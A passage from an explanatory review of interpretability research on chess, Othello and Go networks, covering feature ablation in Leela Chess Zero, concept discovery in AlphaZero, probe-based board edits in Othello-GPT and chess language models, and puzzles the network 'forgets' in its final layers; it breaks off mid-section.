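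Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, also scored features from 1 to 5 without knowing which type they were looking at. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for consistency, attention features 3.73 and the network's ordinary neurons 2.05. The players also judged the sparse features more complex, at 2.25 and 2.54 compared with 1.45 for the neurons. The attention features might have scored higher if the players had seen which squares each activation came from, but Lin and colleagues left this out to keep the comparison blind.

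### Removing a feature and building a graph

Named features are still only correlations until someone edits them. If a feature has strength $a$ and adds the direction $\mathbf{w}$, Lin and colleagues change the residual stream to

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, a\,\mathbf{w}$$

and let the original network continue from there. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes exactly what the feature added. For example, a feature with strength 2 and direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ adds $(1.2, 1.6)$. If the stream is $(3, 1)$, removing the feature leaves $(1.8, -0.6)$. Researchers have steered Maia-2, a network in the Maia series, with sparse features too.

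The effect on a move $m$ is the change in its probability, and the effect on a later feature $j$ is the relative change in its strength:

$$P(m)_{\text{edited}} - P(m)_{\text{original}}, \qquad \frac{a_j^{\text{edited}} - a_j^{\text{original}}}{a_j^{\text{original}}}$$

A graph for one move in one position takes three steps:

1. Remove each active feature in turn and record how the move's probability changes.
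2. Keep the 200 features with the largest effects.
3. Remove each of these again, and draw an arrow to every later feature whose strength changes by more than 10 percent.

A position can have up to 57,600 active features (30 per square in each of 30 steps), and the graph shows a small fraction of them. Softmax links the probabilities of all the moves, so the graph for one move can also include features that only affect the scores of other moves.

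Lin and colleagues checked whether the choice of $\alpha = -1$ matters. They varied $\alpha$ from −2, which reverses a feature's contribution, to +2, which triples it, for 10 random features in each of 100 positions. The probability of the top move changed almost linearly with $\alpha$, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. Removing half of a feature should therefore have about half the effect of removing all of it.

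This regularity may partly reflect the choice of features, since most random features have little influence and small effects tend to look linear. In one position, the correlation was 0.9985 for ten random features and 0.957 for ten of the most influential. The test also changed one feature at a time, so it doesn't show whether the effects of several edits add up. Nor does it show whether the regularity holds for much larger edits, like the one that set a maze network's cheese channel to nine times its usual value.

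### A missed checkmate

The main example is a position where White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8 percent. It gives a higher probability, 35.8 percent, to capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn (fxg7+), and 26.1 percent to another queen capture (Qxd7). Such mistakes are rare, as the network found the right move in 99.6 percent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

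The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Lin and colleagues found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information from d3 to h7. Removing that connection in all three lowered the probability of Qxh7+ from 28.75 to 23.35 percent. Setting $\alpha = -2$ for each feature lowered it to 0.7 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute the small first drop to redundancy, since features in other layers can have the same effect. The three features add very similar directions, which is consistent with this explanation. But setting $\alpha = -2$ reverses a signal instead of removing it, so the drop to 0.7 percent doesn't measure how much the move depends on these features.

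Another edit more directly tests the meaning of a feature for squares that an enemy rook defends. Black's rook on f7 defends the knight on g7, but the knight blocks it from defending the pawn on h7, so the feature is active on g7 and not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, the probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.32 percent, and a later feature marking h7 as a target for the queen went to zero. Both changes fit the edited feature's name, because the queen move would not be mate if the rook defended h7.

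Lin and colleagues argue that the network doesn't settle on the mate because of White's own pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the attack. Removing the pawn from the board has almost the same effect as ablating the layer 0 feature that marks it.

| Move | Original | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (mate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
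| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The proposed explanation is that the pawn makes White's position look secure, which biases the network towards cautious moves and makes it less sensitive to an immediate win. The pawn protects the white queen on h3, and a layer 10 feature for queen exchanges tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. Ablating the pawn feature weakens this queen-exchange feature by 37 percent. It also moves a feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen from g2 to g7.

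Edits to these later features support only a small part of the explanation. Reversing the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of Qxh7+ by 3.62 percentage points, whereas ablating the pawn feature raised it by about 62. Copying the enemy-check feature's activation from g2 to g7 lowered fxg7+ by 3.2 points, compared with about 35 for the ablation. Lin and colleagues also suggest that the network favours moving an unprotected queen, but Qxd7 is also a queen move, and its probability fell almost to zero.

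The ablation raises the logit of Qxh7+ by 1.49 and lowers those of fxg7+ and Qxd7 by 3.05 and 4.19. The increase alone would have raised the mate's probability to about 64 percent, and the two decreases alone to about 72 percent. Some of the decrease may be sound chess, because White's queen is undefended without the pawn. The ablation therefore shows that the network's uncertainty about the mate depends on the pawn, but it doesn't establish that the network gives defence too much weight.

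The explanation rests on one position, but it could be tested on others. A failure rate of 0.4 percent implies about 80 other missed mates in the same 20,000 puzzles. The explanation would have broader support if ablating features for defended pieces recovered the mate in many of these, and did so more often than ablating other features of similar strength.

### Comparing graphs and accounting for errors

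Lin and colleagues also describe a few other positions, including one with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 that Jenner and colleagues used as their example of look-ahead. Features for an attack by the rook are active on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carries information from there to g6. This agrees with the earlier patching results and adds some of the steps in between.

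In a larger sample of positions, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the top two moves. On average, the two sets shared 7.05 percent of their combined features, compared with 0.17 percent for random sets. The overlap was 13.7 percent when both moves started from the same square and 1.63 percent when the network strongly preferred one move. They conclude that the network works on different moves largely in parallel. The 1.63 percent figure is less convincing than the others because the top move in those positions leads by at least 80 percentage points, which leaves the runner-up with at most 10 percent. Lin and colleagues avoid graphs for unlikely moves because noise affects them more.

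The sparse features also don't reproduce everything the network computes. They account for at least 60 percent of the variance in each step's output, and do worst on attention in the middle layers. This error doesn't distort the measured changes in probability, because the edits take place in the original network. But part of the computation has no features, so it can't appear in any graph. If a graph shows no route from a piece to a move, the piece may still affect the move through the missing part.

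### Directions that AlphaZero can teach

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't have. They published the full study in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They searched the network's activations for directions that distinguish a good plan from a worse one, rather than for patterns in general, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders.

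It uses AlphaZero's search as well as its network. From a given position, the search provides a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of an inferior one. The researchers look for the sparsest direction $\mathbf{v}$ that scores the preferred line higher throughout:

$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

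As written, $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{0}$ satisfies every condition, so the inequality needs a positive margin in favour of the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. To favour advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves.

Many of these directions represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept is teachable, they collected positions where the direction separates the preferred line from an inferior one. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move in less than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the directions. Students trained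 on a concept's positions learned more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random test positions, so part of the benefit was not specific to the concept.

The novelty filter asks whether a direction is easier to build from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. If $\mathbf{u}_i^{H}$ and $\mathbf{u}_i^{A}$ are the main directions in the human and AlphaZero games, the score is

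$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{H}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{A}\Big\rVert^2$$

A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original directions. The score measures what occurs in games, so a concept that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could still count as new.

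### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They first solved puzzles chosen using the filtered directions, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
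|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters' scores rose from 25 percent before the lesson to 47 percent after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn push weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

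Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the lessons may have prompted the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general. A comparison with lessons on random AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate this effect from learning a particular concept. The study made such a comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

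An edit shows that a direction affects the network's moves, even if no one can say what the direction represents. Successful teaching shows that the positions a direction picks out share something another player can learn and apply to new positions, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the direction. The grandmasters saw only positions and lines of play, and a direction that merely correlates with a useful idea could have selected the same puzzles.

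### Autoencoders for plans

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined this comparison of good and bad lines with a sparse autoencoder, using a convolutional Leela Chess Zero network. The input joins the activations of the starting position with those of a later position, from either the best line or a worse one. Half of the design is a set of common features $\mathbf{c}$, meant to describe the starting position, and the other half a set of differentiating features $\mathbf{d}$, meant to describe the plan. An extra loss encourages this division:

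$$\lVert\mathbf{c}^+ - \mathbf{c}^-\rVert_1 + \lVert\mathbf{d}^+ \odot \mathbf{d}^-\rVert_1$$

The first term is zero when the common features are the same for both lines, and the second is zero when no differentiating feature is active for both.

Some of the features look meaningful, including one that seems to mark threats by a rook, but Poupart picked these examples by hand. The quantitative evidence was weak. A probe for distinguishing good lines from bad ones had an F1 score of 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones, although only the differentiating features should have contained that information. Poupart didn't edit the features, so their effect on moves is unknown.

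### A policy that acts through concepts

Another option is to build a policy that can use only a fixed set of concepts. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) did this for Go on a 7 × 7 board. A trained convolutional network turns each position into 128 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts positions into 64 groups. A new policy receives only the group's number, so it treats all positions in a group alike, apart from ruling out illegal moves. The new policy won 99.1 percent of games against the program GnuGo, about the same as the original network.

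Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced each position's group number with five others in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4 percent of the 2,500 trials. The group number is the policy's only input, so it was bound to control the move, and the experiment measures how often different groups lead to different moves. In Leela, by contrast, a feature might have had no effect on the move.

Pravetz tested which concepts matter most by having the policy play a random legal move whenever a particular group came up. The most common group, C47, covered 33.0 percent of positions, and randomising its moves lowered the win rate from 100 to 90.6 percent. C16 covered only 15.4 percent, but randomising its moves lowered the win rate to 51.8 percent. A concept's frequency is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The drop in win rate may also reflect how harmful a bad move is in those positions, because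 this ablation replaces the move instead of removing information.

Repeating the clustering with different random starting points produced only partly similar groups. GnuGo is also a weak test on such a small board, because another of Pravetz's policies beat it 98 percent of the time while assigning every position to the same group. In the video game Breakout, the method reduced the agent's score from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, no better than random play. The right move in Breakout depends on where the ball is heading, and the clustering grouped images that looked alike but required opposite moves.

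## Changing the board position a model represents

Researchers can test an edit unusually strictly in a model that receives only a list of moves and must infer the board from it. They find where the model represents the contents of a square and change that representation without changing the list of moves. The rules of the game then determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal.

### Othello-GPT

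In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran this test on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. They trained a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations on 20 million games of random legal moves. This model, Othello-GPT, had no information about the board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every training game that began with it, the rate rose only to 0.02 percent, so the model was not just recalling games.

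Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong at least 20 percent of the time at every layer. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate of only 1.7 percent at best, so Li and colleagues used these nonlinear probes for their edits. If $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the probe's prediction, $B'$ the board they want the model to represent and $L$ the cross-entropy between the two, each step of the edit is

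$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L\big(p(\mathbf{x}), B'\big)}{\partial \mathbf{x}}$$

They repeated the edit at layer 4 and every later layer, because the layers after a single edit partly restored the original board.

The researchers scored each edit by counting the legal moves on the edited board and taking the same number of the model's top predictions. Each illegal move included and each legal move left out counted as an error. The average was 0.12 errors over 1,000 boards that can occur in a game and 0.06 over 1,000 that cannot, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit. Because there are as many predictions as legal moves, each illegal move included leaves out a legal one, so an edit with any errors has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94 percent of the edits produced no errors.

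### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the nonlinear probes were unnecessary. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so its representation switches every turn and a linear probe can't reliably detect black discs across turns. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for black, white and empty.

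Each probe has a direction $\mathbf{p}_{s,d}$ for every square $s$ and state $d$, so an edit only has to add the right one, as in the Sokoban steering experiments:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{p}_{s,d}$$

The effect on legal moves is easiest to see near the start of a game. In Othello-GPT's notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black has opened with C5, which flipped the disc on D5 to black, and White moves next. M marks White's discs ("mine"), Y marks Black's ("yours") and asterisks mark White's legal moves. The edit changes D5 from "yours" to "mine".

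```
     Before the edit      After the edit
     3  4  5  6           3  4  5  6
B    .  .  .  .           .  .  *  .
C    .  *  Y  *           .  *  Y  .
D    .  Y  Y  .           *  Y  M  .
E    .  M  Y  *           .  M  Y  *
F    .  .  .  .           .  .  *  .
```

C6 becomes illegal because it no longer traps a disc on D5. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each now traps a disc between itself and D5. Because the model learned from random moves, it should give each legal move about the same probability. An ideal edit would lower the probability of C6 from 33 percent to zero, raise each of the three new moves from zero to 20 percent, and lower C4 and E6 from 33 percent to 20 percent each. No real game can reach the edited board, because Black's move to C5 always turns D5 black.

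These edits averaged 0.10 errors for changing a disc's owner and 0.02 for erasing a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues also found directions for whether the last move had flipped a disc. Subtracting one of these directions reduced the average from 1.69 errors to 0.49, so the model also uses information about what has just changed. Yuan and Søgaard later trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

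### Larger edits and impossible boards

Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, retrained the model on 5 million games and tried more extensive edits. In one position, changing the owner of two discs at a single layer removed the newly illegal moves from the model's predictions and gave the newly legal moves about the same probability as the other legal moves. Filling an empty square also worked almost perfectly, even though a disc can't appear on a square that nobody has played.

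Some edits also changed squares they were not meant to change. Editing the disc in the corner, A1, also changed the probe's reading of the neighbouring disc on B2. The model then gave a low probability to B4, which was still a legal move on the intended board but not on the board decoded by the probe. The model may represent the two squares along overlapping directions, or the probe may have learned that their discs tend to match.

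To replace a whole board at once, Baldwin ran the probe backwards. The probe multiplies the 512 activations by a matrix $W$ to get 192 scores, three for each square. With the scores $\mathbf{s}$ for the desired board and the pseudoinverse $W^{+}$, the new activations are

$$\mathbf{x}' = W^{+}\mathbf{s}$$

This overwrites everything in the residual stream at that point, including any information the probe doesn't detect. The model's output still largely matched the new board. In about 28,000 tests that inserted the board from one game into another, the edit worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. After edits in earlier layers, the model mostly returned to the real board. Edits in later layers erased information the model needed to work out the legal moves.

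Baldwin could also change whose turn it was in the model's representation. After one such edit at layer 1, the model gave a high probability to nearly all the right moves, but also to two illegal ones. Its middle layers had recomputed the board for the other player and got some squares wrong.

### Removing a chess piece

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied the method to chess games between people. Karvonen trained two models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from Lichess. The models read a game as text, one character at a time, and almost always continue it with a legal move. A linear probe on the larger model identified the contents of a square with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent on an untrained model.

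Removing a random piece would be a weak test because most moves would stay legal. Karvonen therefore removed the piece the model was about to move, in four steps:

1. Find the model's most likely move and the piece that makes it.
2. Subtract the probe's direction for that piece on its square.
3. Sample five moves from the edited model.
4. Check whether they are legal on a board without the piece.

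The table gives the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The first column shows that the edit did more than discourage the model from moving the piece. It also made the model treat the square as empty at least some of the time. After the edit, 92.0 percent of the larger model's moves were legal with the piece removed, but only 85.4 percent were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6 percent were legal only with the piece removed. Such moves, which include moves onto the vacated square, can't have made up more than 0.1 percent without the edit.

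The edit was imprecise, and erasing a pawn on c2 also made the other pawns harder to read. Choosing the best strength for each position raised the share of legal moves to about 98 percent, but this requires first checking which strengths produce legal moves. The layer also mattered. In the smaller model, editing only the fifth layer gave 85.5 percent legal moves, while editing only the first gave 7.7 percent. The first-layer result is far below the 41 percent without an edit, so that edit must have damaged the model's output in other ways.

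### Raising and lowering playing skill

A model can predict human moves better if it estimates how strong the players are. Karvonen's probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent when the probe was applied to an untrained model. Karvonen built a contrastive direction for skill from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The models then played 5,000 games per setting against the weakest level of Stockfish, some from the normal starting position and some after 20 random moves. The table gives their scores, with a draw counting as half a win.

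| Model and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The falls in performance are weak evidence for a skill direction because many kinds of disturbance make a model play worse, though Karvonen found that over 98 percent of the moves remained legal. The rises after a random start are harder to explain as the effect of a disturbance. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, an informal account of the work, Karvonen suggests that the models treat 20 random moves as a sign of weak players and so predict weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of such games as weak, which supports this explanation. The edit recovered only about half of the larger model's lost score, so the model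 may also be worse at handling unfamiliar positions.

### Comparing probes and sparse autoencoders

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders as sources of edits. Their model has 12 layers and 768 activations, and they trained it on 94 million Lichess games. It predicts a move's starting square and then its destination, and its predictions are legal 99.9 percent of the time.

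Instead of sampling moves, they measured how much probability the model gives to legal continuations. If $y_v$ is the probability of continuation $v$ and $G_B$ is the set of continuations that are legal on board $B$, the legal-move probability mass is

$$P(\mathbf{y} \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v$$

This measure uses the whole output, so it doesn't depend on which moves are sampled. Suppose a model gives 60 percent of its probability to moving its bishop, 39 percent to other legal moves and 1 percent to illegal ones. Its score is 0.99 on the real board and 0.39 on a board without the bishop.

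As in Karvonen's test, the edit removes the piece the model is about to move. For a probe direction $\mathbf{u}$, which points away from that piece being on its square, the formula is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \eta\,\frac{\lVert\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x})\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}\,\mathbf{u}$$

The fraction makes the edit's length proportional to the length of the normalised activations. Davis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5. Much smaller values had little effect, and values above 5 produced nonsense.

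For each layer, they trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features and derived directions from it in two ways. In the first, they trained a linear probe on the features and converted its weights back into a direction in activation space. In the second, they took the average features for positions with a piece on a given square and subtracted the average for positions without it.

| Edit | Board used for scoring | Legal-move probability |
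|---|---|---|
| None | Real board | 0.997 |
| None | Piece removed | 0.410 |
| Linear probe | Piece removed | 0.888 |
| Autoencoder, either method | Piece removed | About 0.41 |

Davis and colleagues describe these results as success rates of 88 percent for linear probes and 41 percent for autoencoders. The score without any edit is also 0.41, so the autoencoder edits had almost no effect. Their tiny improvement was statistically significant only because the sample contained about 400,000 edits. The linear probe closed about four fifths of the gap between the unedited score of 0.410 and 0.997.

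Random directions of the same length as the probe's left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75 percent of cases, while the probe's direction left it unchanged in only 0.05 percent. This separation is much clearer than in the Sokoban experiments. Davis and colleagues also tried adding activations from slightly later in the same game, which reduced the score on the real board to 0.550 and gave only 0.620 on the later one. Because this didn't remove the current activations, the edit may have mixed two positions.

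Davis and colleagues think the autoencoders failed because their training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require features to correspond to individual pieces. This fits the earlier finding that autoencoder features often represent arrangements of several pieces. However, the experiment tested only directions for a chosen piece, and not removing the contribution of a single active feature, as Lin and colleagues did in Leela. It therefore doesn't show that sparse features are useless for edits.

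### Where the edits fail

The preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) also breaks the linear probe's results down by layer and square. Edits before layer 2 had very little effect. Edits between layers 3 and 7 worked best, and later ones were less effective, although the probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8. The proposed explanation is that early edits happen before the model has computed the relevant part of the board, and late edits happen after it has used that information. Baldwin's whole-board edits show a similar pattern.

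Edits to Black's pieces worked worst on queens on White's back rank, especially on a1. Black's pawns promote on this rank, and the model makes most of its illegal predictions just after promotions, which are rare in its training data. The edits may therefore fail where the model's own representation is unreliable.

A legal prediction can still be the wrong one for the edited board. In one example, the game began with White's pawn going to e4 and Black's to d5, and the model gave 75.8 percent to capturing the d5 pawn. Davis and colleagues then edited two of Black's pawns so that the represented board matched a game in which Black had replied with e5 instead:

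$$\mathbf{u} = W_{d7}[p] + W_{e5}[p] - W_{d5}[p] - W_{e7}[p]$$

Here $W_s[p]$ is the probe's direction for a black pawn on square $s$. The e4 pawn was now blocked, and the probability of moving it became negligible. The model gave 76 percent to moving the d2 pawn, which is legal, but human players usually bring out the g1 knight in this position. Running the unedited model on a game that began with e4 and e5 would show whether the edit reproduced the model's normal predictions for that board.

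### One board or many local rules

One objection is that these models have no single representation of the board, only a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that follows one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

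Singh and colleagues looked for more of these rules by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from facts about the board. The trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The researchers then ablated the neurons that respond to a particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For moves outside the central 4 × 4 squares, this lowered the move's logit by 1.85 on average when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.68 when a different pattern did. But the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in only 7.7 percent of cases, so other parts of the model must also support it.

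The edits are compatible with these findings. A model can use many local rules to work out the board and many more to find legal moves, as long as the rules for legal moves use the board worked out by the first set. In the worked example, changing D5 should affect moves along a row, a column and a diagonal. If the rules for those moves used the move list directly, changing the representation of D5 would not affect them. Baldwin's whole-board edits are stronger evidence because they erase everything else in the residual stream at that point, although attention can still bring in information from earlier moves.

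Other results suggest that the model doesn't rely only on its board representation to predict legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. The model may use shortcuts when few squares are empty, since most of those squares are then legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in this phase, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so any shortcuts don't fully replace that representation.

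Davis and colleagues tested whether their chess model represents a position the same way regardless of the order of moves leading to it. Activations for the same position reached through different move orders were more alike than those for random positions, and the difference grew from layer to layer. This suggests a common representation of the position, but the similarity in the last layers could also arise because the same position has the same suitable next moves.

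What these results say about whether a model understands the game is a separate question, which a later section covers.

### Why king safety needs a different test

The rules of chess don't determine how a network should play after an edit to a concept such as king safety. A network edited to represent its king as less safe might castle, exchange queens or attack first, depending on the position. A chess engine can find the best move on the real board, but king safety follows from where the pieces are, so there is no board with the same arrangement and a less safe king for the engine to analyze. In Othello, however, changing a disc produces another board with its own legal moves, even if no game can reach that board.

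Li and colleagues had a related difficulty with a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. They edited one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the top move changed. The important squares were almost always those that made the move legal in the model trained on random games, but many other squares also mattered in the championship model. That is plausible for a model that predicts strategic moves, but we can't use the rules of Othello to check whether the model gave those squares the right importance.

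Strategic concepts are also harder to separate from the board. Baldwin trained another Othello model on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner. A probe identified the preferred corner with 99 percent accuracy, but a similar probe reached 93 percent on a model trained without such preferences, because the disc positions already contain much of this information. Baldwin's edits could make a move towards another corner the most likely, but could not fully reverse a preference. They also changed the represented board, and stronger edits made the model give all moves, legal or not, similar probabilities.

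In Leela, even the test for individual pieces would need to change. Illegal moves always get a probability of zero, so researchers would have to examine their raw logits, which training may have left meaningless. To test an edit to king safety, they could compare the edited policy with the network's policy on real positions where the king is less safe but the material is the same. They would also need to check that the edit leaves other concepts unchanged and has a larger effect than edits along matched random directions.

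## Recovering better moves from a network that plays worse ones

A chess puzzle has one right move, so researchers can check whether editing a network's caution helps it find that move. Sandmann and colleagues did this in Leela Chess Zero, using puzzles that an earlier layer solves but the full network gets wrong. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, which plays worse when given a lower player rating. Both groups recovered many of the right moves. Explaining why the networks had played other moves is harder.

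### Puzzles lost in the last layers

In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The table shows the probabilities that the logit lens gives at different layers for this move and for a quiet queen move to c8, which the full network ranks first.

| Decoded after | Queen takes f1 (correct) | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
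| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call positions like this forgotten puzzles. To collect them, they filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had for their look-ahead study, and left out mates in one. They kept a puzzle if the right first move ranked first after some earlier layer but not in the final output. The full network also had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the preceding moves had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters and were solved by the network. Four other Leela networks also lose solutions that their earlier layers had found.

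In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. The right move is usually a capture (77.9 percent) or a check (76.9 percent), and many are both. In 68.3 percent of cases the network plays a quiet move instead.

In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move above the position after the network's own choice. But it detects most of these wins only after the right move has been played, so the two heads don't disagree about the same position. On average, the value head gives the solver a 21.6 percent chance of winning before the move and 75.6 percent after it. In the example, the chance rises from 1.4 to 99.8 percent.

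### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

An earlier layer might rank the right move first by luck, because the policies decoded from early layers mostly favour captures and most of these solutions are captures. In the example, the queen capture ranks first after the first layer, long before the layers where Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9 percent of the puzzles they could test, patching the landing square of the third move had a larger effect than 95 percent of patches to random squares. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In over a tenth of the puzzles, the right move's log-odds fell by more than 1.5 when they zeroed the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move's landing square to that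 of the first. In the example, this reduced the probability of the queen capture from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. The effects of patching and zeroing were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles.

These results show that look-ahead still affects the right move's probability, but not that it produced the earlier layer's solution. To test that, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the same weight removed the move from first place in 29.9 percent of them, compared with 5.8 percent for the head's largest other weight. Zeroing the first weight together with its counterpart in another head, L13H3, raised the share to 44.4 percent. These figures are lower bounds on how often the solution depends on look-ahead, because the information can travel by other routes. Still, the experiment demonstrates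 this dependence in fewer than half of the puzzles where it was most likely to appear.

Much of the loss happens in the network's final feed-forward step. Just before it, the right move ranks first in 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, and after it in none, by definition. But the policy decoded after layer 13 ranks the right move first in only 76.7 percent of the puzzles the full network solves. The last layer therefore corrects about 5,500 puzzles, while it spoils about 3,800 others that the layer 13 policy solved. The forgotten puzzles may be a side effect of a step that usually improves the policy.

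### What training would have rewarded

Leela's developers trained its policy to predict the results of search, not to solve puzzles. If search had also favoured the quiet moves, the network would have been doing what it was trained to do. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the right move, and the right move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of puzzles.

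The training target would therefore have strongly favoured the solution. In 77.5 percent of forgotten puzzles, the policy decoded after layer 13 had a lower training loss against this target than the final policy did. The same was true in only 7.3 percent of solved puzzles.

The positions probably never occurred in training. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the network learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in ordinary games, and that this preference overrides the solution in unusual positions where a sacrifice works. The full engine can usually correct the mistake by searching. It found the right first move in 53.7 percent of forgotten puzzles when limited to searching eight positions, and in 97.8 percent when limited to 800.

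### The concept-preference score

To measure caution, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, as McGrath and colleagues had for their probes. But they didn't train probes. They calculated how a concept would change, on average, if one drew a move from the policy:

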